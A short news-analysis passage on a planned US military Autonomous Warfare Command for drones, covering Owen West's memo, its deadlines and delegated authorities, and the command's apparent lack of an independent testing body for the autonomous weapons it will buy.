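The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities," which could include buying its own equipment. Vincent reports that Owen West, who leads the project, has taken leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which runs Drone Dominance. His November 30 memo set a deadline of December 31 for discussing the command's purchasing powers with Congress and a target of January 7, 2027, for sending Trump a nominee for commander. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law in time.

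The command's mission, according to the memo, is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed forces. Vincent's report on the memo names no one to test what the command buys. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a test agency that is at least separate from the program offices. A new command would have to create one, borrow theirs, or rely on contests like the Gauntlets, which are run by the people buying the drones. Contests might be enough for piloted quadcopters, but the command will also handle autonomous weapons, many of which cost too little to trigger automatic oversight by the operational test office. Congress could name an independent tester in the law that creates the command, though it may not get the chance if Hegseth sets the command up by delegation.
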